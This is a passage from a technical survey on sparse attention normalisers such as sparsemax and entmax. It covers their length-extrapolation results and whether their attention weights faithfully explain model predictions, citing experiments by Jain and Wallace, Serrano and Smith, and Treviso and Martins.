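Results on other tasks were more mixed. ASEntmax reversed sequences of 256 tokens with 96.4% accuracy, while softmax and Scalable-Softmax scored zero. But on copying 4,096 tokens, Scalable-Softmax reached 95.8%, ASEntmax 86.6% and softmax 85.5%. ASEntmax learned a negative γ in every head on the copying task, which suggests that copying needs denser attention. The published scores of plain 1.5-entmax are identical for copying and reversing, so at least one set is probably an error. On sorting 256 tokens, ASEntmax reached 79.7% and softmax scored zero, but softmax without position information reached 46.6%, so some of the gap comes from pairing softmax with NAPE.

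The comparison with adaptive temperature uses a task from Veličković and colleagues, in which a model with a single attention head must find the largest item in a set. Training sets had at most 16 items. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Normaliser | 16 items | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 98.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 |
| Softmax, adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 |
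| Softmax, fixed temperature 0.0004 | 99.2 | 89.4 | 71.4 | 43.4 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.4 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 44.7 |
| 1.5-entmax | 99.4 | 89.9 | 65.1 | 36.8 |
| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 82.8 | 53.4 |
| ASEntmax, γ = 1 | 99.5 | 93.1 | 76.2 | 44.5 |
| ASEntmax, γ = 3 | 99.6 | 96.0 | 85.9 | 62.7 |

Adaptive temperature helped only slightly. The best ASEntmax model was clearly the most accurate, but the experimenters set its γ by hand. With γ = 1, ASEntmax was about as accurate as Scalable-Softmax and close to ordinary softmax at a very low fixed temperature. This task has exactly one relevant item, so any method that concentrates the weights strongly tends to do well.

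### Language models beyond their training length

Vasylenko and colleagues also tested their 420-million-parameter language models, which they had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. They measured perplexity on scientific articles and the share of planted facts that each model found, using an easy and a harder version of the search. With NAPE, the results were:

| Normaliser | Perplexity, arXiv articles, 16K tokens | Perplexity, PubMed articles, 16K tokens | Easy search, 16K tokens (%) | Harder search, 8K tokens (%) |
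|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12.71 | 18.23 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 12.31 | 14.72 | 75.2 | 14.8 |
| 1.5-entmax | 10.07 | 13.02 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 10.01 | 12.90 | 97.4 | 25.4 |

Plain 1.5-entmax achieved nearly all of the improvement in perplexity but was almost as bad as softmax at the easy search, where length-dependent scaling made the bigger difference. A low perplexity on long text is therefore poor evidence that a model can find a particular fact in it.

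The ranking also changed with the position encoding. With RoPE and a 50-fold increase in its base frequency, plain 1.5-entmax scored 100% on the easy search and 32.4% on the harder one, ahead of ASEntmax at 94.0% and 7.2%. But that setting made all the models worse at predicting the last word of short passages.

### Concentrated weights on the wrong text

In *DashAttention*, Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) summarise each block of text as one vector, use entmax to select a variable number of blocks, and apply softmax to the tokens in those blocks. They argue that this design avoids dispersion, and report accuracy comparable to full attention when the model skips 75% of the text.

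A November 2026 comparison was less favourable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained 345-million-parameter models on 8,000-token texts, all with the same position method. They compared DashAttention with full softmax attention and with two designs that select a fixed number of blocks, Native Sparse Attention and HiLS. The table shows how much attention entropy changed between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, and how often each model found a single planted fact:

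| Attention | Change in entropy | Found at 32K tokens (%) | Found at 128K tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 2.64 | 75 | 0 |
| DashAttention | 1.38 | 13 | 0 |
| Native Sparse Attention | 0.31 | 25 | 9 |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 100 | 100 |

DashAttention's entropy changed only about half as much as that of full softmax attention, yet it retrieved the fact far less often at 32,000 tokens. DashAttention applies entmax to block summaries, so this result does not carry over directly to models that apply entmax to every token. Stable entropy does not help if the selected blocks leave out the fact, and Native Sparse Attention failed even though its entropy was nearly stable. Hu and colleagues found that, beyond the training length, it gave the block containing the fact the top rank much less often, while HiLS's ranking barely changed.

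## Does a zero weight mean a word did not matter?

It is easy to list the positions that received weight from sparsemax or entmax. Whether a reader can treat them as the words behind the prediction and dismiss all the others depends on how the network uses the weights and on what the explanation is for.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. Treviso (2023), in *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation*, evaluates explanation methods using a third quality, simulability, which is how well someone who sees the explanation can guess the model's prediction.

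Suppose a film-review classifier has learned a silly shortcut and labels every review that mentions Tuesday as negative. Given "A slow thriller I saw on Tuesday", it predicts "negative" purely because of the last word. Three explanations of this prediction differ as follows:

| Highlighted word | Faithful? | Plausible? | Can a reader guess "negative"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | no | yes | yes |
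| "Tuesday" | yes | no | only if the reader knows the shortcut |
| "A", under a code in which highlighting the first word means "negative" | no | no | yes, after learning the code |

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model would not need the explanation. They also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. They doubt that any method can be perfectly faithful, so they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

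### The argument for sparse weights

To explain a softmax model's prediction, people usually pick the few words with the most weight after the model has made it. Treviso and Martins propose using every word with nonzero weight instead, which they call selective attention. They argue that this favours faithfulness, because the classifier selects the words itself as part of making its decision. They compare selective attention to a classic technique for linear models that sets the coefficients of unhelpful variables to exactly zero. Jain and Wallace, who criticised the use of softmax attention as explanation, also named hard, sparse attention as a promising remedy.

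Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A position with zero weight adds nothing to the context vector.
2. The hidden state at a position stands for the word at that position.
3. A word's information reaches the prediction by no other route.
4. Among the words that do get weight, a larger weight means more influence.
5. A shorter list of words serves the reader better.

The first three are needed to conclude that a word with zero weight did not matter. The fourth concerns the ranking of the remaining words, and the fifth concerns how useful the list is to a reader.

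### What a zero weight removes

The first premise is exactly true, because zero times any hidden state is zero.

Sparse normalisers also have a stronger property. If the other scores stay the same, deleting a zero-weight position leaves all the other weights unchanged, just as adding a low-scoring one does. The deleted position contributed nothing to the total weight, so the threshold τ stays where it was. With softmax, deleting any position raises all the remaining weights. For the example scores (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0):

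| Normaliser | All four positions | Without position 4 | Without positions 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.532, 0.323, 0.119, 0.026 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 | 0.622, 0.378 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.671, 0.324, 0.005, 0 | 0.671, 0.324, 0.005 | 0.674, 0.326 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750, 0.250, 0, 0 | 0.750, 0.250, 0 | 0.750, 0.250 |

Under 1.5-entmax, the third position has a small positive weight, so deleting it does change the others slightly.

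This guarantee covers deleting a position from the attention step, after the network has computed the hidden states and scores. It does not cover deleting the word from the text, because the network then computes the hidden states and scores from a different sentence.

### "The film was not good"

A classifier reads "The film was not good" with a recurrent encoder and applies sparsemax to score the hidden states. Suppose the score of "good" is at least 1 higher than every other score, so "good" gets all the weight and "not" gets none. The encoder reads "not" before "good", so the hidden state at "good" can represent a negated "good". For simplicity, suppose that hidden state is a single number, −1 after "not" and +1 otherwise, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the context vector is above zero.

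| Change | Hidden state at "good" | Weight on "good" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | negative |
| Delete the position of "not" from attention | −1 | 1 | negative |
| Delete the word "not" from the sentence | +1 | 1 | positive |

The weight on "not" is exactly zero, yet deleting the word reverses the prediction. The second premise is false here, because the hidden state at "good" represents more than the word "good".

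Experiments suggest that such mixing is common in recurrent models. Jain and Wallace compared softmax attention weights with a gradient measure of feature importance, which estimates how much the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the threshold), which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. One encoder was recurrent and the other processed each word separately. The ranges cover the different predicted classes:

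| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Each word separately |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

Part of this contrast arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. If each word affects only its own hidden state, its gradient is then proportional to its attention weight, which makes the two rankings more similar. But they also removed words one at a time and measured the change in the output, which avoids this problem. Agreement with attention was again higher for the separate-word encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

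In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the attention step itself in classifiers for topics and review ratings. They set the largest attention weights to zero one after another, rescaling the rest, until the predicted class changed. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to zero a large share of the weights. They had to zero fewer when the encoder combined each word only with its near neighbours, and far fewer when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words by importance about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states.

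All of these were softmax models. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, later found extensive mixing under sparsemax too.

Training can even produce low weights on words that matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain "impermissible" words but still use them to make predictions.

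Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) showed in *Attention is not not Explanation* that hidden states still keep some connection to their own words. They applied the attention weights of a trained recurrent model to a simpler model that processed each word separately. If the weights were unrelated to individual words, they should not have helped the simpler model. On IMDB, that model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the transferred weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. On hospital notes labelled for diabetes, the corresponding scores were 0.753, 0.699 and 0.404. On SST, the transferred weights helped much less, with a score of 0.824 against 0.812 for equal weights.

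A different design avoids the mixing problem by selecting words before the main encoder reads them, so the classifier receives only the selected text. Jain and Wallace wrote of such models that the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction. Sparsemax over hidden states offers no such guarantee, because it selects only after the words have mixed. Even with early selection, the selected words can be a misleading explanation if the selecting network reads the whole text. That network could predict a label and encode it in its choice of words, much like the code in the Tuesday example.

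### Other routes to the prediction

In the simplest text classifiers, the final layer receives only the context vector, so a word can affect the output only through the hidden states and the scores computed from them. In the sentence-pair model in which Martins and Astudillo first tested sparsemax, a word can also affect the output through the last hidden state of the first sentence.

In a transformer, a word can affect the output through many routes other than a single attention weight. Each layer adds the output of attention to a position's existing hidden state through a residual connection, so a position that gives itself zero weight still carries its own information forward.

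Each layer also has several heads, and a word that one head excludes may get weight from another. If each of eight heads independently excluded 90% of words, a given word would still get weight from at least one head 57% of the time. Real heads are not independent, so this figure only illustrates why a zero in one head is weak evidence that the word did not matter.

Information can also travel through intermediate positions. In one layer, "good" may take in information from "not". In the next, the position that makes the prediction may attend only to "good". It gives "not" a weight of zero but still receives the negation through "good".

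Bastings and Filippova base their case against attention as explanation on this gap. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, while saliency methods account for the whole path from the input words to the output. These methods include multiplying a word's gradient by its input vector, passing relevance scores backwards through the layers, and erasing words one at a time. Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to prefer attention when a developer wants to know which words mattered most for a prediction. Many saliency methods need only one forward and one backward pass, so saving computation is not much of a reason either.

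Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiments, and they acknowledge that saliency has problems too. A text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is odd, even if the missing word was unimportant. They also note that most of the debate concerned text classifiers, where random attention weights barely affect accuracy. Translation models get much worse when their attention weights are all equal, so findings about classifiers may not apply to them.

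More recent work on language models gives attention a better, though limited, role in explanation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to predict how removing parts of a prompt would change the probability of a model's answer. To remove a piece of text, they blocked attention to it in every head of every layer, which is necessary to cut a word off completely.

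Averaging the attention weights over all heads predicted these effects poorly for some models, including Phi-3.5-mini. They therefore learned a separate coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals per example. On new examples, the weighted sum predicted the effects about as well as methods that run dozens of removals for every answer. It also clearly beat a gradient measure, but that measure was the size of the gradient, which Bastings and Filippova distinguish from saliency.

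So attention weights in language models contain usable information about influence. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed removal experiments to find out which heads to trust, and their models used softmax, so the result does not show that zero weights would help.

### Weight and influence

Even if each hidden state stood for exactly one word, the weights alone would not show how much each word contributed. Take a two-class model whose last step multiplies the context vector by a vector w and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. That result is

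w·c = p₁(w·h₁) + p₂(w·h₂) + … + pₖ(w·hₖ).

Position i contributes pᵢ(w·hᵢ), so its effect depends on the size and direction of its hidden state as well as on its weight. In the running example, sparsemax gives the first two positions weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If w·h₁ = 0.2 and w·h₂ = −2, their contributions are 0.15 and −0.50. The total is −0.35, so the prediction is negative even though the first position, which has three quarters of the weight, contributes positively.

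A position with zero weight contributes zero in this formula, whatever its hidden state. Differences in vector size therefore make the ranking of the selected words less reliable, but not the distinction between selected and excluded words.

The formula also helps to interpret Serrano and Smith's comparison of rankings. The derivative of the output with respect to weight pᵢ is w·hᵢ, so multiplying this gradient by the weight gives position i's exact contribution to the output. Their models had more than two classes, but the same reasoning applies approximately. For 10 of their 16 models with encoders, ranking positions by gradient alone changed the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half of the test documents. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

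They also removed only the top-weighted sentence from documents in which the model attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Across four datasets, removing this sentence changed the decision in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, while removing a random sentence from the same documents did not. The top sentence usually had more effect than a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the decision.

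In transformers, the relevant vectors are the value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of each value vector after multiplying it by its weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction and define the contribution of position j as

pⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ),

where vⱼ is the value vector after the head's output transformation, o is the output of attention, and the cosine measures how closely the two align. Within one head the contributions sum to one, but some can be negative. If the two numbers in the example above were one-dimensional value vectors, the contributions would be −0.43 and 1.43, while the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

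Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by different measures, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying which tokens mattered. Including vector length improved the ranking, and including direction as well improved it further.

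The clearest mismatch between weight and contribution is the attention sink, a token, often the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats this mismatch as the defining property of a sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary one in five open models. If ordinary value vectors have length 1, a sink with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 would add a vector of length 0.08, while an ordinary token with the remaining weight of 0.2 would add one of length 0.2.

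Sinks seem to let a head do very little. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that when a position attends mainly to short vectors, its hidden state barely changes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone see a more active role for sinks, because their vectors tend to point against those of other tokens and can cancel small unwanted contributions. They left sinks out of their main removal test because deleting them does disproportionate damage.

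Like softmax, sparse normalisers produce weights that sum to one, so a head must still assign weight even when no word is useful to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that attention sinks did not form when the weights of different tokens no longer depended on one another. A sparse head may therefore give a word nonzero weight only because the weight has to go somewhere.

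Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in several language models, which increased the average attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Behaviour hardly changed in GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model, and the effects in OPT roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens matter through their hidden states rather than through the attention they receive.

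The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In the LLaMA model, the average weight rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and this increase was checked only for tokens five positions back, whereas the missing effects were at distances of 40 to 90. The result does show that more attention on a whole class of words need not change what a model does.

### Different weights, same prediction

If large weights mark the words responsible for a prediction, moving that weight to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested this by keeping the hidden states fixed and replacing the weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01, a firmly negative score. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

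They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the notes of patients whom the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in those notes determine the classification.

Mixed hidden states help to explain these results. Replacing weights p with weights q changes the context vector by the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ. If all the hidden states are nearly the same, this sum is nearly zero, because both sets of weights add up to one. This is true even with exact zeros. A sparsemax model with similar hidden states could put all its weight on any one of several words and make the same prediction, so the word it selected would be weak evidence of which words mattered.

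Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that produces them and searched for new weights separately for each text. Such a search can adjust well over a hundred weights and has to preserve only one output, so its success is not surprising. They also argued that attention provides one possible explanation, and that finding a second does not make the first false.

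They first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions in which every attention weight was equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets from further tests, since attention cannot explain much in a model that works equally well without it.

Next they trained complete models to match the original predictions while using very different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining datasets, with almost no loss of F1. The difference between the old and new weights averaged at least 0.4, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's central finding therefore holds under the stricter test, although the trained alternatives were less extreme than those found separately for each text.

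The simpler model, which processes words separately, usually performed poorly with the new weights. Its F1 fell to 0.700 on IMDB and 0.592 on SST, well below its scores with equal weights. On notes about anaemia, however, the new weights worked as well as the originals. Ordinary training thus tends to find weights that are informative about words, but a model can predict accurately without such weights. This supports treating attention as a clue to be checked, but gives little support for reading a single heatmap as the reason for a prediction.

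### What a short list leaves out

Treviso and Martins appeal to parsimony, the principle that simpler explanations are better. A list of three words is easier to read than 300 weights, but sparse attention does not always produce a short list. For example, 1.5-entmax kept about 60 words of an average Yelp review. A short list can also omit information that a reader needs.

A list of the words with nonzero weights can omit context. For "The film was not good", the list could contain only "good", next to a prediction of "negative". A reader would probably guess "positive" from the list, or think the prediction was a mistake.

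A list of the words with nonzero weight can omit evidence that the model would have used if the selected word had been missing. Suppose a review calls a film "dull, slow and far too long", and all the weight falls on "dull". Without that word, the weight might move to "slow" and the prediction would stay negative. The list makes the decision seem to depend on "dull" alone, although the review gave several sufficient reasons. Removing words one at a time would also mislead, because no single removal changes the prediction, so every word looks unimportant.

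Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight all the plausible reasons in such cases, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason. A developer looking for a shortcut like "Tuesday" needs all of them, while someone sorting reviews may not. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that a complete list could be very long. In several of their models, the decision on a typical document changed only after they had removed nearly everything that attention covered.

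A list of words also doesn't show whether each word counted for or against the prediction, or how the words combined. Bastings and Filippova make the same criticism of saliency scores, which explain a prediction only in a very narrow sense.

A short list may also look more trustworthy than it is. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt the prediction.

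## Can a reader guess the prediction from the selected words?

In 2020, Treviso and Martins tested explanations by showing a reader only the selected words and counting how often the reader correctly guessed the classifier's prediction. Their results are the best evidence so far for sparse attention as explanation, but they come from small recurrent classifiers, and most of the readers were simple models.

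### Classifier, explainer and layperson

The test has three parts. A classifier C reads a text x and predicts a label. An explainer E picks some words from the text and passes them on as an unordered list, the message. A layperson L, who has not seen the text, guesses the label from the message. The communication success rate, or CSR, is the share of texts for which the guess matches the prediction:

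CSR = (1/N) Σ [C(xₙ) = L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ)))],

where N is the number of test texts and the square bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. The guess has to match the classifier's prediction, not the correct label.

In the main experiments, the layperson is a linear model that gives each word a weight for each label and adds the weights up. It learns these weights from messages paired with the classifier's predictions. Treviso and Martins kept the model simple because a more powerful one might guess well even from poor explanations. For SNLI's sentence pairs, the message contains words from the first sentence only, and the layperson also receives the whole second sentence.

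An attention explainer can choose its words in two ways. Top-k attention sends the k words with the most weight, with k set to 5 for SST, 4 for SNLI and 10 for the other datasets. Selective attention sends every word with nonzero weight, so the number of words varies from text to text.

### Results with a machine layperson

CSR on the test sets, in per cent, was:

| Explainer | Classifier | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
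|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k random words | Softmax | 69.41 | 67.30 | 92.38 | 58.27 | 75.83 |
| Top-k gradient | Softmax | 79.35 | 86.30 | 96.49 | 70.54 | 76.74 |
| Erasure | Softmax | 80.12 | 92.17 | 97.31 | 78.72 | 77.88 |
| Top-k attention | Softmax | 84.18 | 93.06 | 97.59 | 81.00 | 78.66 |
| Top-k attention | 1.5-entmax | 85.23 | 93.32 | 97.29 | 82.20 | 80.23 |
| Top-k attention | Sparsemax | 85.23 | 93.34 | 95.92 | 82.50 | 82.89 |
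| Selective attention | 1.5-entmax | 83.96 | 92.55 | 97.30 | 81.38 | 77.25 |
| Selective attention | Sparsemax | 85.23 | 93.24 | 95.92 | 83.55 | 82.04 |
| Bernoulli | Its own | 82.37 | 91.66 | 96.91 | 84.93 | 76.81 |
| HardKuma | Its own | 85.17 | 94.72 | 97.11 | 87.39 | 74.98 |

The four explainers of the softmax classifier are directly comparable. Attention beat gradients on every dataset, by 1.1 points on AG News and 10.5 on Yelp. Erasure came close to attention, but this version also uses attention weights to choose words. It selects the word with the largest weight, blanks it out, reruns the classifier and repeats until it has k words. On IMDB, its messages had an 85% overlap with those of top-k attention.

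Top-k words from the sparse classifiers scored higher than those from the softmax classifier on four of the five datasets and lower on the fifth, AG News. Their lead was largest on SNLI, where sparsemax was 4.2 points ahead of softmax.

We can't strictly rank the normalisers by these gaps. Treviso and Martins say that CSR is comparable only between explainers of the same classifier, and here each normaliser has its own. Some classifiers' predictions are easier to guess than others'. For example, a classifier that predicted "positive" for every text would reach a CSR of 100% with any message. The sparsemax classifier may have scored well on SNLI because its top words are more informative, or because it relies on simpler cues that a linear model can copy.

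Differences in message length also complicate the comparison. On SST and AG News, sparsemax scores exactly the same with top-k and selective attention, which suggests that its top-k messages left out zero-weight words and so often had fewer than k words. Sparsemax kept about four words of an average AG News article, while the softmax messages had ten, and this could explain the reversed order on that dataset.

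A smaller experiment on English-to-German translation gives a fairer comparison, because it includes a baseline for each model. The layperson sees the translation so far and k source words, and has to guess the next word that the system produced:

| Source words shown | Gradient (softmax model) | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.99 | 21.99 | 22.31 | 22.14 |
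| 1 | 35.21 | 62.58 | 62.53 | 62.21 |
| 3 | 38.33 | 62.82 | 63.48 | 61.94 |
| 5 | 40.30 | 62.64 | 62.69 | 61.92 |

The three systems' predictions were about equally easy to guess without any source words. Adding three words raised CSR by 40.8 points for softmax, 41.2 for 1.5-entmax and 39.8 for sparsemax. Attention was far more informative than gradients here, but the choice of normaliser made almost no difference.

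The top-k and selective messages of a sparse model explain the same classifier, so comparing them tests selective attention directly. With 1.5-entmax, sending every word with nonzero weight rather than only the top k lowered CSR on four datasets, including a 3-point drop on SNLI, and left it unchanged on AG News. With sparsemax, it raised CSR by about a point on Yelp and lowered it by almost as much on SNLI. Selective attention removes the need to choose k, but it did not generally make predictions easier to guess than a well-chosen k did.

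Bernoulli and HardKuma are stochastic rationale models. They randomly select words using learned probabilities, then classify the text from those words. HardKuma had the highest CSR of all on IMDB and Yelp, but it is a different classifier, so its score isn't strictly comparable either. Treviso and Martins think the main advantage of sparse attention over these models is that it is simpler to train, because it involves no random sampling.

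### Why longer messages can be worse

More words do not always help. On IMDB, SNLI and the translation task, CSR first rose with k and then fell when messages became too long.

The selection of words gives the layperson information about the classifier, which is lost when the message contains every word. Suppose a classifier reads "great cast, great music, dull film", puts most of its attention on "dull" and predicts "negative". A layperson that counts "great" as +1 and "dull" as −1 guesses correctly from the one-word message "dull". Given the full text, the layperson has no information about what the classifier attended to. It acts as an ordinary word-counting classifier, adds up +1, +1 and −1, and guesses "positive".

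At the other extreme, an empty message also contains no information about the classifier. On SNLI, the layperson still reached about 74% with an empty message, because the second sentence alone often reveals the label. Adding a single word from the first sentence raised this by at least 4 points.

Even with a good message length, a single word can change the layperson's guess. One IMDB review complains about a dull detective series but praises its "excellent theme song". The softmax message was "wished excellent remembered miscast figuring", and the layperson wrongly guessed "positive". The 1.5-entmax message had "Strangely" in place of "figuring", and the layperson correctly guessed "negative".

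### Results with human readers

Treviso and Martins then replaced the machine layperson with people. They drew 200 film reviews from IMDB and 200 sentence pairs from SNLI, leaving out pairs labelled "neutral". Two annotators per dataset saw the selected words in shuffled order, as a word cloud, and guessed the label. They did not know which explainer had chosen the words. For SNLI they could read the whole second sentence. The last column shows how often their guesses matched the correct label, regardless of what the classifier predicted. All figures are percentages:

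| Explainer | IMDB, people | IMDB, machine | SNLI, people | SNLI, machine | SNLI, people: correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k gradient | 73.50 | 84.50 | 65.75 | 72.50 | 76.75 |
| Erasure | 89.25 | 94.00 | 72.50 | 73.50 | 83.50 |
| Top-k softmax | 89.25 | 93.00 | 72.00 | 76.50 | 82.75 |
| Top-k 1.5-entmax | 89.25 | 92.50 | 70.00 | 81.50 | 80.50 |
| Top-k sparsemax | 89.00 | 89.50 | 68.25 | 88.00 | 80.25 |
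| Selective 1.5-entmax | 86.50 | 92.50 | 75.25 | 77.00 | 87.00 |
| Selective sparsemax | 87.75 | 92.50 | 72.25 | 82.00 | 85.00 |
| HardKuma | 83.75 | 93.50 | 79.25 | 71.50 | 87.50 |
| Jointly trained | 96.75 | 98.50 | 58.00 | 93.50 | 70.00 |

On IMDB, annotators guessed the prediction about equally well from the top-k words of all three normalisers. The difference between 89.25% and 89.00% is one judgement out of 400. The annotators felt surer with sparse attention, though, ticking "unsure" for 9% of the reviews with either sparse normaliser, compared with 23% with softmax.

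On SNLI, the machine layperson's score rose from 76.50% with softmax to 88.00% with sparsemax, while the human score fell from 72.00% to 68.25%. People were also unsure more often with sparsemax, for 38% of pairs instead of 25%. A drop of 3.75 points on 200 pairs could easily be chance, so it is not good evidence that sparsemax made the messages worse for people. Still, the machine layperson's clear gain did not carry over to people. A likely reason is that the machine had learned from many messages which selections go with which label, whereas people could only go by what the words mean.

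On SNLI, selective attention had a higher human score than top-k attention, by 5.25 points with 1.5-entmax and 4 points with sparsemax. Each comparison used the same classifier for both methods, but the selective messages were longer. The 1.5-entmax message contained nearly the whole first sentence, so annotators could almost read the pair and work out the answer themselves. On IMDB, selective messages were also longer, but they lowered the human score slightly.

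The last column suggests that the annotators worked out the answer for themselves. With every explainer in the table, their guesses on SNLI matched the correct label more often than they matched the classifier's prediction. A general weakness of CSR is that a high score doesn't rule this out. Someone who ignores the classifier and always gives the correct answer gets a CSR equal to the classifier's accuracy, which is about 92% on IMDB. The texts that the classifier gets wrong are therefore the most informative, because judging them correctly leads to a wrong guess about its prediction.

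### Training the explainer and the layperson together

CSR can also serve as a training goal. Treviso and Martins trained a separate explainer together with a machine layperson to explain the finished softmax classifier. They minimised

−log p(ŷ | m) + ‖h̃ − h‖²,

where ŷ is the classifier's prediction, m the message, and p(ŷ | m) the probability that the layperson gives to that prediction. The second term makes the explainer predict the classifier's average hidden state h, so that its choice of words has some link to the classifier's computation. The explainer used sparsemax during training because its selection has to be differentiable.

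The two models could learn a code, such as highlighting the first word to mean "negative", which would give a perfect CSR without explaining anything. To discourage this, Treviso and Martins banned 127 common words from the messages and usually hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer. By the end of training, the explainer received the prediction with probability β = 20%.

Treviso and Martins also varied β. CSR on the IMDB validation data rose from 93.04% with β at zero to 98.52% at 20% and 99.92% at 100%, when the explainer always saw the prediction. Over the same range, the entropy of the words in the messages fell from 6.16 to 3.72, as the explainer kept reusing a smaller set of words. The entropy was above 9 for the other trained explainers and attention methods. Treviso and Martins conclude that CSR alone doesn't capture the quality of an explanation.

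People guessed the classifier's predictions much more often on IMDB than on SNLI. On IMDB, they guessed 96.75% of the predictions from fewer than three words on average, such as "great excellent". Their guesses matched the correct label only 89.25% of the time, so they also guessed many of the classifier's wrong predictions. On SNLI, the machine layperson guessed 93.50% of the predictions from the joint explainer's messages, but people guessed only 58.00% and were unsure about 65% of the pairs. The explainer and the machine layperson were evidently using signals that people could not interpret.

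Even the IMDB success doesn't make the explanation faithful, because an explainer that can infer the classifier's prediction may select words that suggest that label to a reader, whether or not the classifier relied on them. Treviso wrote in his 2023 thesis that there was still no theory of when such codes between explainer and reader arise, or of how to prevent them without ad hoc rules.

### Explanations that help a student model

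One way around the problem is to withhold the explanation when the reader has to guess. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) builds on a test by Pruthi and colleagues in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, the model being explained. The student sees explanations only during training. It then gets new inputs without explanations, so a code for the label can't help it.

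Fernandes and colleagues also improve the explanations themselves. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The student adjusts to match the teacher's predictions and to make its own attention-based explanations resemble the teacher's.
2. The explainer adjusts so that a student trained on its explanations predicts the teacher's outputs better on other examples. The teacher itself stays fixed.

The teacher is a transformer, so the explainer has to combine many attention heads. It averages each head's attention scores over all queries, which gives one list of scores sʰ per head, and then computes

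explanation = softmax(λ₁s¹ + λ₂s² + … ),

where the coefficients λ come from sparsemax, so many heads get a coefficient of exactly zero. The sparsity is in the choice of heads. The outer function is softmax, so every word still gets some weight, and the results can't show whether zero weights on words help a reader.

On IMDB, with a small teacher of 48 heads, students agreed with the teacher on the following percentages of reviews. Each figure is the median of five students:

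| Explanations during training | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72 | 83.44 | 84.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 82.99 | 81.79 | 84.20 |
| Attention, all heads equally | 83.00 | 85.72 | 90.08 |
| Attention, learned coefficients | 91.48 | 92.56 | 92.84 |

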